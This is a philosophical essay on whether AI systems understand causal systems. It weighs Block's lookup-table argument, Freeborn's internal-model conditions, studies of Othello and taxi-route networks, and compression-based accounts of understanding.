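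Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one participant makes sense throughout. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, including a long series of w-questions about springs, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own skill at chess.

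An obvious objection is that the table would be too large, since Block himself mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber considers what the laws of nature would allow. He concludes in his summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorising machine could pass a conversational test of no more than a few seconds.

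Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a *definition* of intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly. Shieber defends the claim that passing a long test can show that a system has more than good behaviour, even though passing doesn't logically guarantee it. Both can be right, because Block's machine is a serious problem for the claim that understanding *consists in* answering questions, but much less of a problem for using the answers as evidence of understanding.

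A supporter of the ability account could add that the system must find its answers without an astronomically large search or memory. Block considers a similar amendment and points out that its supporters have accepted his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. But they need not accept that the internal processes must be human. Block's argument rules out only one way of producing answers, and he says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they traded and published with us but turned out to have very different psychological mechanisms.

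### Twenty variables

Suppose a small causal system has 20 variables, each either on or off, and a fixed rule determines each variable from some of those before it. An experimenter can leave each variable alone, set it to on or set it to off, so there are 3²⁰ possible settings, or about 3.5 billion. A table of the results would need a row for every setting, but a program can compute any of them from just 20 equations.

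The length of the twenty equations depends on how many variables each one uses. If each variable depends on two others, each equation covers four cases, and the whole system takes at most 80. If every variable depends on all the earlier ones, the total rises to about a million cases, which is still more than 3,000 times smaller than the table.

Suppose a program has seen a million settings and must answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about settings drawn at random from the whole 3.5 billion. A table of what it has seen covers about one setting in 3,500, so it probably contains none of the thousand. Guessing would get about half of them right. If the program gets them all right, it must have some way to work out new cases from old ones. The natural explanation is that it reuses a compact structure, much smaller than the full table, so broad success is evidence of such a structure.

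This evidence isn't proof, because the full table for a system this small can be built and stored. Twenty yes-or-no values for each of 3.5 billion rows take up 8.7 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Filling the table by experiment would take about 110 years at one experiment per second, but a programmer with the equations could compute every row overnight and then delete the equations. The evidence gets stronger as the target system grows. With 40 variables, there are still only 40 equations, but the table has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ rows and would fill about 61 million one-terabyte drives.

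The programmer's table is a small version of a case that McDermott (2013) uses against Block in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. McDermott argues that automatic rules could turn a program that models a human mind into an "optimized" version that is Block's huge table, without anyone thinking up the replies. If we would credit the original program with mental states, he says, we should credit the table with them too.

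McDermott is right that where the table came from matters, and that nobody needs to have thought of each answer. But the table is still harder to update than the equations. If someone rewires the target so that one variable follows a new rule, only one equation in the program has to change. In the table, every row in which that variable was left alone might have to change, which is a third of the rows, or about 1.2 billion. An ability account can count this difference by including questions about changed rules. But the programmer could then make a bigger table that covers those questions too, so this reply separates the two systems only while the tester can add questions faster than the programmer can add rows.

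A compact system may also have the wrong sort of structure for understanding. Block imagines a computer that behaves exactly like a particular person by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It reuses the same equations and doesn't need a giant table, but Block thinks that when it seems to do philosophy, it is only calculating particle paths. People's intuitions will probably vary more about this machine than about the table. An ability account would count the machine as understanding whatever the person understands, and some people will find that acceptable.

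### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance is what it does on a given test. Either can occur without the other. A paralysed person may understand a spring perfectly but be unable to answer any question about it. The same may be true of a program that contains all 20 equations but can't read the questions' format. Conversely, the man who copies the grandmasters' moves performs well at chess without being competent at it, and a student who has seen the exam paper can do well without knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If developers train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, its score becomes weaker evidence of anything beyond skill at that benchmark.

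An ability account has to be about competence, or it would imply that people stop understanding springs when they fall asleep. Focusing on competence makes the account more plausible but harder to separate from claims about a system's internal workings. Suppose a program answers correctly when an experimenter fixes up to 15 variables but makes mistakes when more are fixed. It might not understand how so many interventions combine, or it might run out of memory. Linguists make a similar distinction when they say that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, even though boredom, limited memory and death prevent them from fully using it. Block argues that nobody can state such an idealisation without distinguishing between parts of the mind, such as the part that processes language and the part that stores information.

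A tester can sometimes find out why a program makes mistakes by changing the conditions of the test, without knowing how the program is built. If the program stops making mistakes when it can write down its intermediate steps, memory was probably the problem, just as it is for a student who needs scrap paper.

### From a finite test to a general ability

A program that answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions correctly could still get millions of settings wrong. We can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.3%, but 0.3% of 3.5 billion settings is more than ten million. This calculation also applies only to questions drawn in the same way. A test that changes at most one variable at a time covers only 41 settings, including the one with no changes, and a test that changes at most two covers only 801. A program could memorise all of these and still fail when someone changes three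 variables at once.

A good score also leaves it unclear which general ability a system has. Chen and colleagues ask whether a program that predicts falls in a vacuum understands falling objects in general or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. More tests can narrow this down, but any claim about an ability covers more cases than anyone has tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is one reason researchers look inside a system. If researchers found the 20 equations and saw the program using them, they would have much better reason to expect correct answers to the other 3.5 billion questions. Someone with an ability account can treat the equations as evidence that the program has the ability and still hold that understanding consists in the ability.

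### Whether the test is neutral between minds

Woodward's test refers only to a system, a target and correct answers. But in any actual test, people choose the questions, the format and the pass mark. Barman and colleagues say that experts should write the questions. They want to align machine understanding with human understanding to make machines more useful to scientists. A program might know a great deal about interactions that no expert thought to ask about, but its score wouldn't reflect this.

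One reply is that a computer can generate the questions instead of a person. If the target has a known causal structure, the computer can draw settings at random, work out the correct answers, and put the same questions to a person and a program. The questions would then depend on the target and not on anyone's interests.

This reply works better for some causal systems than for others. An engineer who built a circuit can supply its structure, but nobody has a complete set of equations for the economy. Questions generated from an economist's model would include the model's mistakes. Testers can sometimes use real experiments instead. Barman and colleagues suggest that scientists collect w-questions that nobody can answer yet, record a program's answers, and grade them after the discoveries are made. A program could score higher than its examiners on such a test.

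Drawing settings at random also involves a choice. Suppose the 20 variables form a chain in which each one copies the one before it. In a random setting, the experimenter fixes about two-thirds of the variables, and each fixed variable stops copying the one before it. The first variable can affect the last only if all the others are left alone, which happens about once in 1.2 billion draws. A program that could follow an effect through no more than three links would still correctly answer at least 80 out of every 81 questions about the last variable. But it couldn't predict how the last variable would respond if someone switched on only the first, which is probably what most people would ask.

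Testers could correct for this by asking more questions with only one or two changes, but a program can memorise those most easily. A sensible test would mix the two kinds. The causal structure alone doesn't determine the mixture, so testers have to decide how much long chains matter compared with complicated combinations. They can do this without referring to human minds and state their choice in advance, for example by committing to ask equally many questions about paths of each length. After that, whether a program passes doesn't depend on who is asking. The pass mark is easier to settle, because testers can publish the score and let a hospital and a toy manufacturer set their own.

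Researchers have faced the problem of format before. As *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out, psychologists who study animals and young children have developed methods to deal with assumptions based on adult humans. Barman and colleagues likewise allow testers to adapt the interface to the agent, such as multiple-choice papers for people and a chat window for language models. But an interface could be too helpful. If it only translates "on" and "off" into a program's symbols, the program still has to find the answer, but if it also works out which variables an intervention will affect, it has supplied part of the answer. A fair rule would be to fix the interface before drawing the questions and to exclude any information about the target's causal structure from it.

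## Understanding as having an accurate internal model

On an internal-model account, a program that calculates a spring's period from the formula can understand springs better than one that looks up the same answers in a table. Defenders of this account have to explain what makes the numbers inside a program a model of a spring.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines what he calls systematic understanding. His definition is about a particular property of the target system, such as a spring's period, because a system may understand one property and not another. A system understands the property to the extent that:

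1. it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
2. the model tracks the property without memorising it;
3. bridge principles connect the terms of the model to the target;
4. the system itself can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

His example is a physics student who uses the equation dN/dt = −λN to study a sample of barium-137m, a radioactive substance. The equation means that the number of nuclei lost per second is proportional to the number left. A million nuclei become 500,000 after one half-life and 250,000 after two. The bridge principles are that t is the time on the laboratory clock, N is the expected number of nuclei that have not decayed, and λ is the measured decay rate. Without these principles, the same equation could also describe a cup of coffee cooling to room temperature.

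The model is adequate for the student's purpose, even though it is not exactly true, since real nuclei decay at random. It also preserves part of the target's structure. If the student combines two samples, the predicted numbers add up just as the nuclei do. A table of past counts would match one sample but would not help the student predict another. Freeborn places pure memorising at the bottom of a scale, where the model's size grows with the number of examples and not with the complexity of the target.

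The conditions do not refer to human beings. Freeborn says a system could meet the conditions and still lack the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

### Changes that should make no difference

To detect memorising, Freeborn proposes a robustness test. Take a situation ω and change it in a way π that should not affect the property. The system's answer should stay about the same:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

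For a program that estimates a spring's period from a photograph, π might be a new background or different lighting. A program that had memorised its training photographs would probably fail under such a change.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because a program that prints "0.63 seconds" for every spring is perfectly stable. Someone also has to decide which changes should make no difference, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on people's interests. For example, the background of a photograph is irrelevant to someone who wants to identify the animal in it, but relevant to a biologist who wants to know where the animal lives.

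The test has a more serious gap when applied to causal systems. A program that predicts storms from a barometer would still work if someone repainted the wall or replaced the barometer with another brand. It isn't memorising, because it predicts storms on days not in its training data. But it would also predict a storm if someone pushed the needle down by hand. Freeborn's basic conditions seem to credit this program with some understanding of storms.

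He sketches a stronger version, causal understanding, that would exclude it. The model would have to represent P(p | do(X = x)), the probability of p when someone sets X to x, and not only P(p | X = x). He does not develop this version, but it is the one that matters for understanding a causal system. It would require correct answers to Woodward's what-if questions, and those answers would have to come from a model.

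### The doughnut

Freeborn's simplest experiment uses a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A formula gives every point in a cube of space a number that is negative inside the dough, zero on its surface and positive outside. With his chosen dimensions, the number is −0.49 in the middle of the dough and 3.51 at the centre of the hole. He trained a network on 262,144 points to predict this number from a point's three coordinates. The network has only 4,481 parameters, one for every 58 points, so it had little room to store the points individually.

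Freeborn then extracted the surface where the network's output is zero and found a single closed surface with exactly one hole. Nobody had given the network any information about holes, and he concludes that it has a structural understanding of this property.

Any network that predicts the numbers well will get the hole right, so the experiment adds little to the fact that this network predicts them well. To close the hole, the network's surface would have to cross the line through the hole's centre. The correct number is never below 3.51 on that line, so the network would have to be badly wrong there.

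It is also unclear whether the network or the investigator found the hole. The network outputs numbers, a standard algorithm builds a surface from them, and a further calculation counts the holes. In one note Freeborn treats the algorithm as the investigator's tool, but in the next he treats the extraction and measurement as part of the system. The difference matters for his fourth condition because, if these steps belong to the investigator, the network contains the information that the torus has one hole but does not derive it.

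### Reading a model into anything

An old objection to internal-model accounts is that an observer can find a model anywhere. Suppose someone records a game of the board game Othello while a clock ticks in the room. Afterwards she writes a codebook in which the first tick stands for the opening position, the second for the position after one move, and so on. Under this codebook, the clock's ticks match the whole game. If such a match were enough, the clock would contain a model of Othello, and so would anything else that passes through enough different states.

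Freeborn replies by restricting the bridge principles. People must fix them before using the system, not choose them later to make it look successful. The system must apply them automatically in normal operation, and they must contribute to what it can do. He also mentions a stronger requirement, that the bridge principles and the learned part work together as one reliable ability, so that the credit doesn't belong to an outside user. The codebook fails because its author wrote it after the game, the clock never uses it, and the next game would need a new one. A language model's rules for cutting text into tokens and for choosing the next token from the probabilities both pass.

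These restrictions still allow a fixed bridge principle to supply most of what a system seems to understand. In another of Freeborn's experiments, a system learned about the orbit of Mars from Tycho Brahe's observations. One version fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. The other could only adjust the size, shape and timing of an ellipse, and it found an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. But people had already supplied the ellipse, which was Kepler's great discovery. Freeborn admits that it is debatable whether the network itself has this understanding or whether it belongs to a larger system with human insight built in.

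The restrictions also explain why a successful probe is only evidence of an internal model. A researcher trains the probe after training the network, and the network never runs it. The probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network might not use it. In Othello, for example, the list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from any activations that preserved the list, even if the network had never computed it.

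Researchers can reduce this risk in three ways. They can train the same probe on a network with random parameters, where it should fail. They can use a linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations and so can do little calculation of its own. The most informative method is to change the activations and see whether the network's output changes as it should.

### The network that played Othello

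In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C5". It never saw a board or the rules. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, so its legality depends on the whole position. The network still predicted legal moves very accurately, even when the researchers left large parts of the tree of possible games out of its training data.

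Freeborn reports that Li and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to identify the contents of a square from the network's activations, with an error rate of about 2%. Similar probes failed on a randomly initialised network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe indicated a different position. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the altered position, even when no legal game could have led to it. This is much stronger evidence of an internal model than the probe result alone, because a network that had only memorised sequences of moves would not be expected to respond in this way.

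Linear probes for black and white discs had failed. Nanda and colleagues instead used linear probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and these read every square almost perfectly. This is a real counterpart of the program that worked with q instead of gravity and time. Researchers who used only the usual human description would have missed how simply the network represented the board.

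Later work narrowed this result. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two of Li's networks, one trained on computer-generated games and the other on championship games. They compared openings that reach the same position by different moves. A network that keeps track of the board should allow the same continuations after both. The two networks had looked similar on earlier tests, but here the one trained on generated games did well, while the one trained on championship games treated most such pairs differently. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on the networks, the championship-trained one failed immediately, while the other still produced nearly perfect games.

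A likely reason is that champions play only a small fraction of the legal moves. A network can predict the champions' moves fairly well without learning what the rules allow in strange positions.

### Directions without a map

Vafa and colleagues also explain why predicting legal moves is a weak test. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that chooses a column at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

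Their main experiment used New York taxi rides. They took the pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan, generated directions between them on a map with 4,580 intersections, and trained networks to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks around the city. Between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks generated were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

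The researchers then asked whether the networks had learned a map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward journeys should be possible after both. Otherwise, some journey should be possible after only one.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same state treated alike | Differences between states recognised |
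|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A probe could find the current intersection over 90% of the time, but the two networks trained on shortest routes rarely treated different ways of reaching the same state alike. This supports Freeborn's view that a successful probe does not show what the network does with the information.

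Vafa and colleagues also used 6,400 generated routes to draw the map that the random-walk network seemed to follow. The map included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that would have to cross other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much more accurate, so occasional random mistakes alone don't explain these false streets.

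A network trained on shortest routes could give a pointless turn a very low probability even if it had a perfect map, because drivers who want the shortest route almost never make such turns. But with a perfect map, it should still complete a valid route after being forced to make one, and it often didn't. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still completed about half its routes when they replaced three-quarters of its turns, so it seems to have a more accurate map than the others, though not a fully correct one.

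A language model can also solve a problem without keeping track of it reliably. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about where three people were sitting. It solved every puzzle that had only one answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, its judgments about which further clues were possible were consistent in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this figure is better evidence about the test than about current systems.

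### Orbits without gravity

The taxi study tested whether a network could continue the sequences it was trained on. A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested what a network would learn next by measuring its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. Someone who knows Newton's laws will make Newtonian guesses from a handful of measurements, and a network with a Newtonian model should do the same.

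Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the rest poorly.

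The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. In five samples they found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

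Part of this failure may be due to missing information. A planet's mass affects the force but hardly affects the planet's own orbit. The network could in principle work out the mass from the planet's slight pull on its sun, but it received positions in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units, and Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005. Missing information doesn't explain the whole failure, because the network could get the distance from the positions, yet three of the five laws leave it out. The network should also have been able to learn how strong the force on each planet is from the examples from our own solar system.

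A more basic question is what the network was supposed to understand. Kepler could predict where the planets would be without a theory of force, and Freeborn counts this as some understanding of their motion. The network may similarly understand something about the shapes of orbits. But the result shows that a system can predict one property almost perfectly and still be unable to answer closely related questions about the same target.

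Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They trained networks of five types on Othello games and then gave them small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. The network of the same general type as Othello-GPT was no more likely than an untrained one to give the same answer for games that reached the same position (scores of 0.703 and 0.708). When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. The networks had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to choose a move.

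This can be consistent with the earlier evidence from probes and altered activations, because a network can use a representation of the board to choose moves and still fail to use it for a different task. But such a failure makes it harder to call the representation a general model of the board.

### Fractured understanding

According to Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis, neural networks often learn real patterns, but as a patchwork of local rules rather than a few general principles. Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the target system. A small, unimportant change to an input can bring it under a different rule and produce a very different result. Networks also pick up cues that work only in the training data, and may mix several factors together so that they can't be separated and reused.

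He supports the hypothesis mainly with other people's findings. Geirhos and colleagues showed that many successful image classifiers rely on shortcuts, which stop working when the test images differ from the training images. Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in language models and found that the models use a collection of rules of thumb rather than a memorised table or the general method. Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number he gave it. It worked for nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones.

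Freeborn also explains why patchworks should be common. Networks are flexible enough to fit the same data in many ways. Training improves them in small steps, so it tends to reach a set of local rules before a general one. Once the local rules work well enough, there is little pressure to replace them. He allows for exceptions where something adds pressure towards simplicity, as in a network that learned to add numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock. People can also build in the right structure. Vafa and colleagues mention a network that recovered Newton's law of gravity after researchers built his laws of motion into its design.

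The taxi and orbit results fit Freeborn's hypothesis well, but the hypothesis would be hard to refute. He claims only that networks characteristically fall short of unified understanding, so neither a unified network nor a fragmented one counts strongly against it. The hypothesis would be more informative if it predicted which questions a given network would get wrong.

Human understanding can be fractured too. Freeborn points out that someone who catches balls easily on Earth would probably miss them on the Moon. If that person still understands something about how balls move, failures in unfamiliar conditions don't show that a network understands nothing.

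### Three tiers, and the evidence for each

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) starts from mechanisms that researchers have found in language models. It takes from Wittgenstein the idea that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections, and distinguishes three tiers of understanding by what a system connects.

*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. A model makes this connection through a feature, which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations at any moment are 1,000 numbers, which specify a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The further the point lies in the feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language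 model. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model named the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still debate how reliable the method for finding such features is.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects features to form facts. For fixed facts, learned weights make the connection, for example by turning on "in San Francisco" when the bridge feature is active. For changing facts, Beckmann and Queloz point to Othello-GPT, which updates its representation of the board after every move.

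*Principled understanding* connects many facts through a general rule. Its mechanism is a circuit, a group of components that together carry out a procedure. One simple circuit completes repeated phrases. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, one component marks "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another component detects that mark and makes "Jordan" more likely as the next word. The circuit works even for random strings. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it doesn't connect any facts. Their main example of principled understanding is the network that learned to add on a circle.

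None of these tiers requires a causal model of the target. A weight that connects the bridge to San Francisco records where the bridge is, but not what would happen to traffic if the bridge closed. The interventions on features and on the Othello board are interventions on the *network*. They show that an internal state causes the network's output, but not whether the network represents causes in the world. To find that out, researchers have to test it with questions about changes to the world.

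Beckmann and Queloz add that language models run different mechanisms in parallel, only some of which look like understanding. They conclude that these models understand, but very differently from humans. Their account is therefore model-relative in spirit, although people still supply the labels for the features.

### What capable behaviour implies

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved, without looking inside any system, that if an agent makes good enough decisions under a wide enough range of interventions, its decisions reveal a causal model of its environment.

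The barometer illustrates this in simplified form. Suppose there is a storm on 20% of days, and an agent wins a prize for betting correctly on whether there will be one. An experimenter pushes the needle down by hand. She also has a machine that causes a storm with probability r, and she tells the agent about both. The chance of a storm is now r + 0.2(1 − r), which reaches one half when r = 0.375. An agent that always makes the best bet will switch from "no storm" to "storm" at that point. Someone who knows only the value of r at which the agent switches can calculate P(storm | do(needle = low)): (0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2. An agent that treated the pushed needle as a real warning would switch at too low a value of r. The experimenter could repeat the procedure with other interventions to find out which variables affect which others, and by how much.

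The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must know which intervention has occurred and must choose well under every mixture of interventions. Its choice must not affect the variables that determine how good the choice is, just as a bet on the weather doesn't affect the weather. The best choice must also depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore that state. If the agent makes mistakes, the recovered model is only approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the mistakes get bigger.

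A second paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, is about agents that do change their surroundings. It assumes an environment with a finite number of fully visible states and unchanging rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If an agent reliably achieves long sequences of goals, its choices reveal roughly how likely each action is to lead to each state. The longer the sequences it can achieve, the more accurate the model recovered from its choices. The result does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead.

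These theorems narrow the gap between ability accounts and internal-model accounts, but they don't close it. They prove that an observer could recover a model from the agent's choices, not that the agent stores one in a compact form. A gigantic table with the best choice for every intervention would satisfy the first theorem, but Freeborn would still call this mere memorisation. The theorems also apply only to agents that choose well enough under interventions. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes broke down after a few detours, so the theorems don't cover them. Language models fall somewhere in between, and applying the theorems to them requires first measuring how well they choose under unfamiliar interventions.

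### Learning causes from text

A language model that learns only from text never intervenes in a system, for example by pushing a needle or closing a valve. It may be impossible to tell which of two causal models is correct from observations alone, as the two pairs of equations for X, Y and Z showed. This seems to imply that a language model can't learn causes.

In a related argument, *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) suggests that when language models answer causal questions correctly, it is because people have already written the answers down. The models' training data include statements such as "altitude affects temperature", and the models learn patterns among those statements. A model could then repeat correct causal claims without being able to reason about causes.

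Unlike a record of barometer readings, a collection of texts includes reports of experiments. If a document states that an engineer raised Y by one unit and Z rose by three, a reader can rule out the pair of equations in which Y has no effect on Z. The reader has learned the result of an intervention without performing one, which is also how most people know that smoking causes cancer. So the argument about observations does not show that text can't teach causal structure. The remaining part of the parrot argument is the worry that models only repeat what they have read.

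One can test this with causal systems that no training text describes. Suppose a prompt describes a switch that controls both a lamp and a fan, which are not otherwise connected. The lamp and the fan always go on and off together, so a model that relied on association would predict that the fan stops when someone unscrews the bulb, while one that represented the causal structure would predict that it keeps running. One correct answer could be luck or familiarity, but consistent success with many unfamiliar arrangements would be hard to explain as repetition. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models can combine facts scattered across their training data and use the result in later tasks, which goes beyond repeating single statements.

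A system can also learn passively how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that intervened on variables to discover how they were connected, then used those connections to reach a goal. The agents could not experiment during training, but when they could later intervene on new systems, they discovered and used causal connections that had never appeared in their training data. Language models could also generalise such strategies from a few worked examples, with the help of explanations. This is good evidence that passive training can teach a method for finding causes, but it does not show that a model can find the causes in a new system without access to interventions, either its own or someone else's.

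Freeborn leaves language models for later work because they raise the questions of whether a model understands language and whether that gives it any understanding of the world. The bridge principles are much harder to specify for a language model than for a game. In Othello, "E3" always stands for the same square, but the word "pressure" may refer to a gas, an artery or a deadline. Researchers would have to show that a model distinguishes these meanings before they could test what it understands about heating a gas.

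## Understanding as compression by a limited observer

A table grows with every new measurement, while a formula stays the same length. Freeborn uses this difference to exclude memorising from his definition of understanding. It is central to other accounts, on which understanding some data means having a short description from which one can recover it. For example, someone who knows that a sequence alternates between 0 and 1, starting with 0, can write out its first million digits without having memorised them.

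### The length of a description

The minimum description length principle says that the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data D using H. If H gives the data a probability P(D|H), then L(D|H) is about −log₂ P(D|H), so the more probable H makes the data, the fewer bits they need.

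Suppose someone drops a steel ball many times and records how far it has fallen after various times, to the nearest centimetre and up to about 10 metres. There are about 1,000 possible distances, so each takes 10 bits to write down. EQUATION's formula might take 300 bits and narrow each distance down to 16 possibilities, leaving a correction of 4 bits per measurement. A formula that includes air resistance might take 500 bits and leave corrections of 2 bits. The totals are then as follows, in bits:

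| Measurements | Table | Simple formula | Formula with air resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 380 | 540 |
| 60 | 600 | 540 | 620 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,300 | 2,500 |

With 20 measurements, the principle favours memorising them. With 60, it favours the formula that ignores air resistance, and it favours including air resistance only when there are more than 100. This reason to idealise doesn't depend on facts about human beings. It differs from Potochnik's reason, because scientists keep using the ideal gas law even when they have plenty of data.

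### Two languages

These numbers depend on the language of the description. Suppose a second language has a symbol for air resistance, which shortens the longer formula from 500 bits to 350. With 60 measurements, that formula and its corrections now take 470 bits, less than the simple formula's 540. Two people who applied the same principle to the same measurements, but used different languages, would therefore choose different theories. With 1,000 measurements they would agree, because the second language saves only 150 bits however much data there is.

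A theorem makes this more general. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant C such that, for every x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

The length of the shortest program that reproduces a set of data depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the lengths differ by at most a constant, C. C is roughly the length of an interpreter written in one language for programs in the other. It hardly matters for huge amounts of data, but for a few pages of observations it can be larger than the difference in length between two rival theories. C can also be as large as someone likes, because anyone can design a language that has a single symbol for a favourite theory.

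The theorem is about the shortest possible programs, but usually nobody can prove that a program is the shortest, so in practice people compare the descriptions they have thought of. If a mind's basic concepts work like a language, a person and an AI system could reasonably prefer different theories when they have little evidence. As evidence accumulates, they should come to agree about which of those theories gives the shorter description.

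### Patterns that nobody has noticed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), used compression to say when a pattern really exists. As Geometry Matters explains his view, data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, which records every item separately. The site shows six 65-kilobyte images of a checkerboard with more and more random noise. A compression program reduces the first to 1 kilobyte and the third to 30, but can't shrink the last.

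The last image might still contain a pattern. On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anybody can devise it. An encrypted photograph looks like noise to everyone without the key, but a short description may exist. So patterns exist independently of any observer, apart from the choice of language, though a particular observer may be unable to use them. Freeborn, who adapts Dennett's definition, adds that the description must support predictions much better than chance.

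### Wilkenfeld on what people can unpack

Wilkenfeld's earlier account of understanding was about manipulating representations. His later paper, *Understanding as Compression* (2019), proposes that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

His example is a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the rules and the general strategy, and can rebuild the rest.

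Compression alone is not enough for understanding. An ordinary compression program can shrink a physics textbook and later restore every word, but it can't work out how far something would fall on the Moon. Wilkenfeld's account can handle this case because it requires the kind of information that is useful in the context, and in a physics exam a copy of the textbook is not useful.

The account is relative to context. Wilkenfeld says he understands logic by the standards of a university course, but perhaps not when a department is choosing between him and the great logician Alfred Tarski. The account is also relative to human limits. For example, logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke. The result is more economical, but most people find it much harder to use, so Wilkenfeld denies that it improves their understanding. Similarly, a computer might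 save space by storing a proof as a pattern of recurring symbols, which would be useless to a person. He regards this dependence on how people think as "a feature rather than a bug".

His definition refers to persons, but we can replace "person" with "system". The computer still wouldn't count as understanding the proof, even though it had stored the pattern of symbols, because the pattern would only let it print the same proof again, not prove anything new. The requirement of useful information therefore excludes this case without referring to human beings.

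### Usable information

To compare systems in this way, we need to say what each of them can do with its data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, represent an observer by a family V of predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input (∅), and returns probabilities for some outcome Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so a predictor that says 50% loses 1 bit and one that is certain and right loses nothing. Their definitions are:

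H_V(Y) = the lowest average loss in V without the input
H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average loss in V with the input
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The last quantity, the drop in the best achievable loss, is the usable information. It is never negative, because V must allow the observer to ignore the input. If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals Shannon information, the standard measure.

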